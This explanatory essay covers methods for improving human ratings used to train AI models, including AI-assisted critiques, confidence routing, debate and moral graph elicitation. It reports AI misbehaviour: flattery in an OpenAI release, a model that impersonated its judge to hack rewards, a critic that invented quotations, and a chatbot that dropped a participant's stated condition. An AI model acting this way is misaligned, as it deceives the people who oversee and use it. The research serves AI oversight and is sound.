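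The testers who noticed the problem were also relying on a feeling, and they could not describe it precisely enough to stop the release. Their intuition had a better basis than a user's first reaction, because they had used many earlier versions and knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience with good feedback makes intuition more trustworthy. Even if OpenAI had asked the testers for figures to support their case, it would have had none to compare with the users' approval, because it had no measure of flattery.

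OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user reactions look good. It also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people tire of praise or discover that the advice was bad, but it will help less when someone has come to believe something false and remains grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

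## Raters given AI explanations, evidence or tools

An AI assistant that looked up the outdated workplace policy might have exposed the error before the user's first rating. Several developers have tried giving raters this kind of help. Google DeepMind calls the general approach amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes it part of the company's first line of defence against AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

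An AI assistant can give raters information they lacked, but it can also let them avoid thinking for themselves. A rater who reads a persuasive explanation and then picks the answer it supports may have checked the reasoning or simply accepted it, and the label is the same in both cases. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts an AI's view that is wrong.

### Critiques and explanations

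Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Raters then listed the faults in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw planted by another person, which raters found 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. Their criticisms were valid about as often with help (71%) as alone (73%), so they were not just accepting whatever the model wrote.

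Listing faults in one summary is a different task from choosing between two. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving raters critiques while they compared answers. Human-written critiques made the raters more accurate, judged against the combined verdict of five unassisted raters, but the gains from the model's critiques were so small that they could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too many labels, so it did not establish whether the model's critiques improve preference labels.

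Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, on code in which contractors had hidden bugs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but caught fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT. They wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's draft than when they worked alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The contractors deleted only some of these, so assisted reviews contained more false alarms than unassisted ones but fewer than CriticGPT's own.

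CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT had selected suspicious answers. Some contractors may also have believed wrong critiques, and these answers had no planted bugs to check against. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from labels but add new, consistent ones, which collecting more labels would not average out.

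Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how often people adopt an AI's mistakes in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Online workers judged whether claims were true, using claims from a game in which players try to fool people. The workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages, and 74% with an explanation ChatGPT wrote from the same passages. The explanations also cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one.

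People who read ChatGPT's explanation were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, but their errors followed ChatGPT's much more closely. When ChatGPT had reached the wrong conclusion, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and those claims account for more than half of the explanation group's mistakes. A model trained on that group's labels would learn ChatGPT's errors too.

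### Sending doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied the problem in more detail, using 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Less specialised online raters, who could search the web, matched the key 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or six raters per sentence matched it 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%.

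The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotes, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. This AI matched the key 87.7% of the time. Replacing it with the raters would have made the labels worse, so the researchers looked for the sentences on which people were still more accurate.

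The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and discarding badly formatted outputs left 33 runs on average. The AI's verdict was the one most of the remaining runs gave, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. The routing rule accepts the AI's verdict if confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise uses the raters' majority vote. For example, if 25 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, confidence is 0.76 and the AI's verdict stands, but if only 20 do, confidence is 0.61 and the raters' vote is used instead.

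The rule sent 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, to human raters. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the raters' majority for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing the results on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be smaller, though a range of other thresholds also did better than the AI alone.

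Routing does not correct the AI's confident mistakes, because raters never check sentences above the threshold. These figures imply that the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and that about 125 of those errors were above the threshold. A developer who uses such a rule could also send raters a random sample of the confident verdicts to find out what kind of errors they contain.

### Evidence without a verdict

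Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, which people already judged better than the AI did. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 raters in each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences in three of the conditions. The 45% in the last row is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the source.

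| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Search results without the selected quotes made little difference (68.7% accuracy), so probably much of the benefit came from the AI picking out the relevant passages.

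A verdict answers the rater's question, so the rater can accept it, whereas a rater given only a quote has to work out whether it supports the sentence. The quotes may also have been sound when the verdict was wrong. For example, the AI might find a page with the correct date but misread it and call a false sentence accurate. A rater who sees only the quote can still spot the mismatch. A program also checked that each quote matched the search results word for word, but nothing checked the AI's reasoning.

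Every form of assistance made raters slower than those who worked alone, so raters who over-relied on the AI were not rushing. Some spent extra time and still ended up further from the truth. On-screen warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent over-reliance. When the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

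The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict would lead to more accurate ratings than showing quotes alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a rater who sees its verdict. A developer should therefore show the verdict and still ask a person to decide only in the narrow range between those figures. This calculation is rough, because raters may trust an assistant more as they see it succeed. But it shows why a design that works across a whole dataset can fail on the hard cases that a routing rule selects.

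Over-reliance also undermines majority voting. Suppose five raters independently judge a sentence that the AI got wrong. If each has a 61.5% chance of being right, as the unassisted raters did, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only 41% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further. The numbers would differ in practice because real sentences vary in difficulty. But extra labels from raters who have all read the same wrong explanation will mostly repeat its error.

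### What happened as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the search results and quotes on screen to get a reliable majority vote. The assisted raters' majority vote matched the key on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Using that vote for the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using unassisted raters.

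The two-point gain probably overstates how much the quotes helped. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, and the assisted ratings came from a later experiment open to all previous participants. A final round compared practised raters with and without quotes. Unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with quote-assisted raters, a difference that could easily be chance.

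Practised raters had probably become better at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes saved them effort but added little new information. Weaker raters may also have dropped out over time. Showing the full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, because the raters' own judgment had improved and they lost more by deferring to the AI. A developer who adopts a tool after one trial therefore needs to keep a group of unassisted raters for comparison, or the tool may start to lower label quality without anyone noticing.

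### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to delay the advice, without changing it, so that people think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give an answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them, or click a button to see them.

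When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time in choosing which ingredient to remove. With the three delaying designs, that fell to 48%. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose it 49% of the time. Across all questions, people were about as accurate with the delaying designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

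Participants also tended to like a design less if it made them rely less on wrong advice. The delaying designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to others. Developers cannot assume that paid raters enjoy it, so these designs may be less helpful for rating work.

Initial answers have a use in preference labeling that the experiment did not examine. If a developer stores both the first and final labels and later finds a fault in the assistant, they can go back to the first labels or check whether the raters who changed their answers all moved in the same direction. The final labels may still be biased, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

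### Whether the method works on other tasks

Several of the same ideas worked much less well on a wider range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items, including science questions, long stories and conversations in which one person might be deceiving another. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance.

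People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect routing rule could have improved on the AI's accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points. Those items were also hard to identify, because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception items, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right. Jain and colleagues' rule worked because their AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly closely, so a developer would have to check that this holds for a new task before using such a rule.

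Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the items where the model was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but on average the suggestions did not make raters worse on the items the AI got wrong. More often, the suggestions failed to help, partly because raters settled on the first one even when the second was correct.

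In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, gave people the ones it was unsure about and combined the answers. This helped a good deal with long stories but not at all with deception. For one conversation about gardening, the AI's questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously, so the raters may have answered every question well without addressing deception. The same could happen with preference labels if an assistant breaks "Which answer is better?" into easily checked parts and leaves out tact.

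### Questions without an answer key

All the measurements of over-reliance depend on an answer key, because researchers can say that an explanation misled a rater only if they know the sentence was false. A rater comparing replies to a grieving user might first prefer the blunt one, then switch after reading an AI's case for the gentle one. Researchers have no answer key for deciding whether that rater noticed something important or gave in to a well-written argument. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that moral questions may already lack a good source of correct labels.

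They also argue that on questions of human preference, people are by definition more accurate than any AI. That is a good reason to keep asking people, but it does not make every label authoritative. If people partly construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argues, they draw on any explanation shown on the screen. The label still comes from the rater, but a different explanation might have led to a different label, as different arguments did in Humphrey and Kruse's gambling experiment.

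The finding about evidence applies best to the factual parts of a judgment. Suppose a user's brother has not repaid a loan, and one answer recommends a formal letter while the other recommends a conversation. An assistant can quote the law on unwritten loans, and the rater can check the quote and still decide how much the relationship matters. If the assistant says that the conversation is the more caring choice, the rater has no comparable source to check. Even accurate quotes can steer the rater. If the assistant presents five passages on legal rights and none on family disputes, it suggests that the question is mainly a legal one.

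Confidence routing works less well for questions of taste and value than for factual questions. The AI's confidence measures how often its runs agree, and on a question of taste they may all agree on a view that many people reject. Routing would then send raters only the cases where the runs disagree, and leave the AI to decide the ones where it consistently differs from the raters. A developer can count such errors on factual questions by checking an answer key, but on questions of value can find them only by asking people about cases where the AI's confidence is high.

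A developer can still measure how far an assistant sways its raters without knowing the right answer. The assistant could write an equally strong case for each of two answers, and the developer could show each rater one of the cases at random. If 70% of raters pick answer A after reading the case for A, and 40% do after reading the case for B, the difference in explanation has shifted the result by 30 percentage points and reversed the majority. A reward model trained on labels from only one of these groups would learn a preference that depended on which case the assistant had made.

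## Raters who hear two AIs debate

An assistant that argues for only one answer can sway a rater towards that answer whether or not it is right. In a debate, the rater hears a case for each answer, and each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge well unaided.

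### How debate and consultancy work

Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. The developer trains both AIs on the judge's verdicts and can then use an AI's opening answer without running the debate.

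Irving and colleagues give the example of someone deciding where to go on vacation. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The judge has heard nothing about beaches or air fares, but a strong opponent would have raised them if they could have changed the result. The judge can therefore decide from a single line of argument, without reading a much larger set of arguments that nobody has time to read.

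Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In most experiments the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong about half the time. The judge can question the AI over several rounds before deciding.

The case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the false one, while the opponent only needs to expose one flaw. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a billion. Bob asks how many of them are below half a billion. If the total is wrong, Alice's count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

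Irving and colleagues describe the general principle with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out, q the question, x an AI's answer and y a reply to it. A judge who hears one AI can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some answer x passes the check. When a critic can reply, the answer has to pass whatever the critic says:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

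Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, including which player can force a win in many board games. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the class a judge could settle by checking one AI's answer.

The theory assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues question whether people can fill that role. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and they may lose track of a long exchange. Some conclusions also depend on adding up many weak pieces of evidence, so no single point decides the matter. Training an AI to be convincing also sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and the main safeguard is an opponent that wins by exposing deception.

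*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify the judge's existing tendencies. Judges who drop a bias once someone points it out would improve, but those who enjoy hearing it confirmed would get worse. The paper also describes an informal debate between two experts on theoretical computer science. The lay judge believed the lying expert. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out. The researchers let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

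### Why the early results were mixed

In the first experiments on reading comprehension, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better after debate than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text and found that debates between stronger AIs helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

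Debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit may come from debaters quoting the decisive passage rather than arguing about it. That would fit Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, where selected quotes helped raters who could already search the web, but a debate condition did no better than baseline.

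### Debates about COVID-19

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AIs had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions. Each session took about 11 minutes.

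| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate but sceptics somewhat more accurate. Rahman and colleagues report that debate had a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy for the mainstream group, but about half of that came from consultancy lowering the group's accuracy. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

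Most of the harm to accuracy came from consultants arguing against correct first answers. Among judges who started out right and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream group were still right at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The study doesn't establish why. Sceptics may be harder to talk out of an answer, though they were nearly as willing as the mainstream group to drop a wrong answer when the consultant was right.

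The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Across the published subgroups combined, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, judges would be more accurate with a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time than they were with debate. Assuming the consultant is wrong half the time is reasonable for an AI that may be trying to mislead, but pessimistic for an ordinary assistant on familiar questions.

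### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for an experiment on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than an existing market. Participants picked a statement, read the AIs' arguments and picked again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

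| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The headline result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect of debate. The group, which had 92 people judging by the percentages, began well below the 50% expected from guessing. If that low start was partly bad luck, their scores would have risen on a second try even without a debate. The next two groups in the table also read a debate before giving their second answers, and neither improved significantly after correction for multiple tests. Pooling the three groups gives a rise from about 48%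 to 59%. This gain of about ten points is a more cautious estimate, and it is closer to the seven points in the COVID-19 study.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker than the two results suggest. After the session, 57.6% of the debate group and 48.8% of the consultancy group were right, a difference that could be due to chance, according to a simple test. The COVID-19 study provides stronger evidence that debate is better.

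Carro and colleagues hoped that someone who changed their mind about one claim would also do better on related ones. Participants who read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such transfer would matter for preference labels because a rater who learned something general about a topic would need fewer debates than one who learned only the answer to a single question.

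Groups did best when the researchers combined their members' answers without any discussion. In confidence-weighted voting, each person's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence. This gave the right answer 65.3% of the time after the debates, up from 45.8% before. An unweighted vote reached 62.5%. The researchers calculated both by reanalysing answers they had already collected, so nobody has yet tested the voting rule on new participants. Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time.

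People who discussed the question for three to ten minutes after the debate did not become more accurate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. The raters in Stiennon and colleagues' summary project agreed far more often after discussion, but a group can agree more without being right more often.

### When the judge is an AI

Developers can't pay people to judge millions of debates, so most plans for training rely on an AI judge. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debates could add little, while the small ones may have been unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

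Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what makes an AI judge's labels better. In their version of debate, a strong model solves a coding or logic problem and defends its solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy version has no critic, but the model still defends its own answer, which makes the comparison fairer than if it had to argue for an answer it would reject.

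The critic improved the labels in three of the five model pairs tested. In those pairs, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as correct) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is useful for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more answers like it.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add mathematics problems in an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The experiments can't separate these explanations well,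 since the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the labels. A developer who only wants better labels could therefore ask for one independent critique, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, and skip the rest of the debate.

### Training models through debate

A judge that labels existing answers well may do badly once models are trained to get its approval. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, describes an early attempt to train debaters against each other. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate was the only method they tried in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate judgments.

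In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

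In the ordinary version, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. If six votes are yes, the solver's reward is 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, who sees the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's, so if the solver gets 0.75, the critic gets 0.25.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already approved the solution. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there for much longer. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45%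 of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers.

The two-point gain is modest. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The solver also had to write answers that could withstand attack, and comments impersonating the judge no longer won reliably.

But the critic also learned tricks. It argued over trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems and sometimes used bold type and emphatic language. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had to cap its critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict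 the debaters.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend a critic that argues as hard as it can, even dishonestly. They compare it to a defence attorney, whose job is to argue the client's case regardless of guilt. The developer keeps only the solver's first answer, so the critic's conduct matters less than its effect on that answer. They are less happy with the critic's bold type and capital letters, which look to them like attempts to hack the judge. In their plan, people would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of rating individual answers.

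In one failed experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, as developers do when collecting preference labels. The model learned to hack this judge even faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The test was preliminary and the judge was an AI, but it suggests that a side-by-side comparison is not enough to protect a judge, who still has to find the errors in each solution without a critic to point them out.

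### Whether debate yields considered values

Questions about COVID-19 claims, the history of supersonic aircraft and competition mathematics all have right answers. Success on them shows that debate can correct factual mistakes, which many preference labels contain, but not that it helps people work out what they value.

The vacation debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* involves both facts and the judge's preferences. In one version, Alice objects that Bali is too hot and Bob answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The judge can check that against their own experience, much as they could check a fact about passports. So a debate might help a rater by reminding them of something they care about but had overlooked.

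The argument about lies helps much less when neither debater is lying. Two AIs could argue over whether a grieving user needs a frank answer or a gentle one, and both say only true things. Neither would have a false claim to expose, so the rater may side with whichever AI argues better.

Hearing both sides should still be better than hearing one. In Humphrey and Kruse's gambling experiment, many people moved towards whichever argument they had read, and a debate would have shown them both arguments. But a debate's format can also bias the result. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. In their later paper, they cite no other debate experiment on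 subjective questions.

The same study found that models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is hard. On questions of value it is also a concern, because labels from such debates would tend to favour opinions the models already held. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality, even though the researchers had designed that personality to clash with the models' own views. The researchers did not measure whether a person's values became clearer or more settled.

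AI debaters can express values clearly. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams rated debates without knowing who had written them. They gave GPT-5.4's debates 6.01 out of 7 for making values clear, compared with 5.77 for human debates. But they picked the human debates as more focused in 74% of direct comparisons. A rater who hears several values mentioned in passing may still not know which one should decide the case.

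When the correct answers aren't known, researchers would need another measure of success. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing questions on which people are known to be biased, and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes doing this with a well-known experiment in which employers responded differently to identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody can say for certain which applicants deserve an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. If debate reduces the name's effect, the judgments have improved in at least that respect.

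To test debate for preference labels, a researcher could randomly assign raters to read a debate about two chat answers or to spend the same time rereading the answers. Some weeks later, the researcher could check which group more often still agreed with its labels. The researcher could also ask raters for their view after each statement in the debate. If a rater is still switching between the answers at the end, either the debate stopped too early or the rater has no settled preference.

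The most demanding test would be to run several debates about the same two answers, varying which AI argues each side and which speaks last. Raters should mostly reach the same verdict each time. If they prefer the frank answer after one debate and the gentle one after another, a reward model trained on their labels would learn which AI argued better.

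## Asking raters for reasons and values

In a debate, the AIs supply the reasons and the rater picks a winner. A developer can also ask raters for their own reasons, such as what they care about in a situation, which good qualities an answer has, or why they chose as they did. The developer can then read and dispute those reasons, which isn't possible with a choice alone. But people may not know why they prefer something, and an interviewer can lead them to give reasons that aren't their own.

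### From a hard case to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose collecting statements of value instead of choices between answers. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone looking for a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend in needs it to be open and wants it to feel intimate. Only intimacy is a value here, because the person cherishes it.

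Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a hard case. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its response. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a time when they faced a similar choice and what they paid attention to. It turns the replies into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to pay attention to.

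One participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it is murder. When the chatbot asked about their own experience, the participant recalled being frightened by a pregnancy scare in college and said they would have had an abortion at the time. They said they had since matured in their faith, and now thought about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which lists situations where religious beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

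The card is a poor record of the conversation. It mentions loyalty and blessing, which the participant never brought up, and leaves out both the fear and the concern for other people's feelings. Some of the wording may be someone else's, because the program shows participants an existing card when it classifies that card as expressing the same value as their own. The participant objected that ChatGPT should not encourage people of other religions to follow their faith. The chatbot answered that the card would only guide ChatGPT's conversations with this participant, although the study was collecting values for a model that everyone would use. The participant accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted it without that condition.

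In the next stage, participants judge which values are wiser. GPT-4 writes stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and decides whether the person became wiser in each. The new value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. In a story about the homework case, a person who wanted to instil discipline realizes that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for that.

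If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context. These arrows form the moral graph. The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, in which an arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more. In the religious part of the abortion graph, the value ranked highest was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which calls for ChatGPT to consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. The participant's original demand, that ChatGPT tell her not to have an abortion, does not appear in it.

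### What the trial showed

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the process produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle among them. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 71% said that it had clarified their thinking, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report from the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organization behind the method.

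The researchers also showed participants their value's final position, alongside one value that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Again, 89% agreed that the position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers treat this as evidence that people endorsed the value judged wiser over their own. But people can accept that a ranking is fair and still disagree with it.

The agreement about wisdom may also be largely due to GPT-4, which wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. If it does, circles may be rare more because GPT-4 was consistent than because Americans share a view. The researchers could test this by writing an equally convincing story for the opposite move and showing it to a different group.

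Participants also chose which cards would be wise to apply to their case. They picked cards written for other cases about as often (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations. The result could also mean that many cards were too general to fit one situation better than another, which would undermine the claim that they give precise guidance.

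One result suggests that the graph can pick up relevant experience. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one case, based on about 13 conversations.

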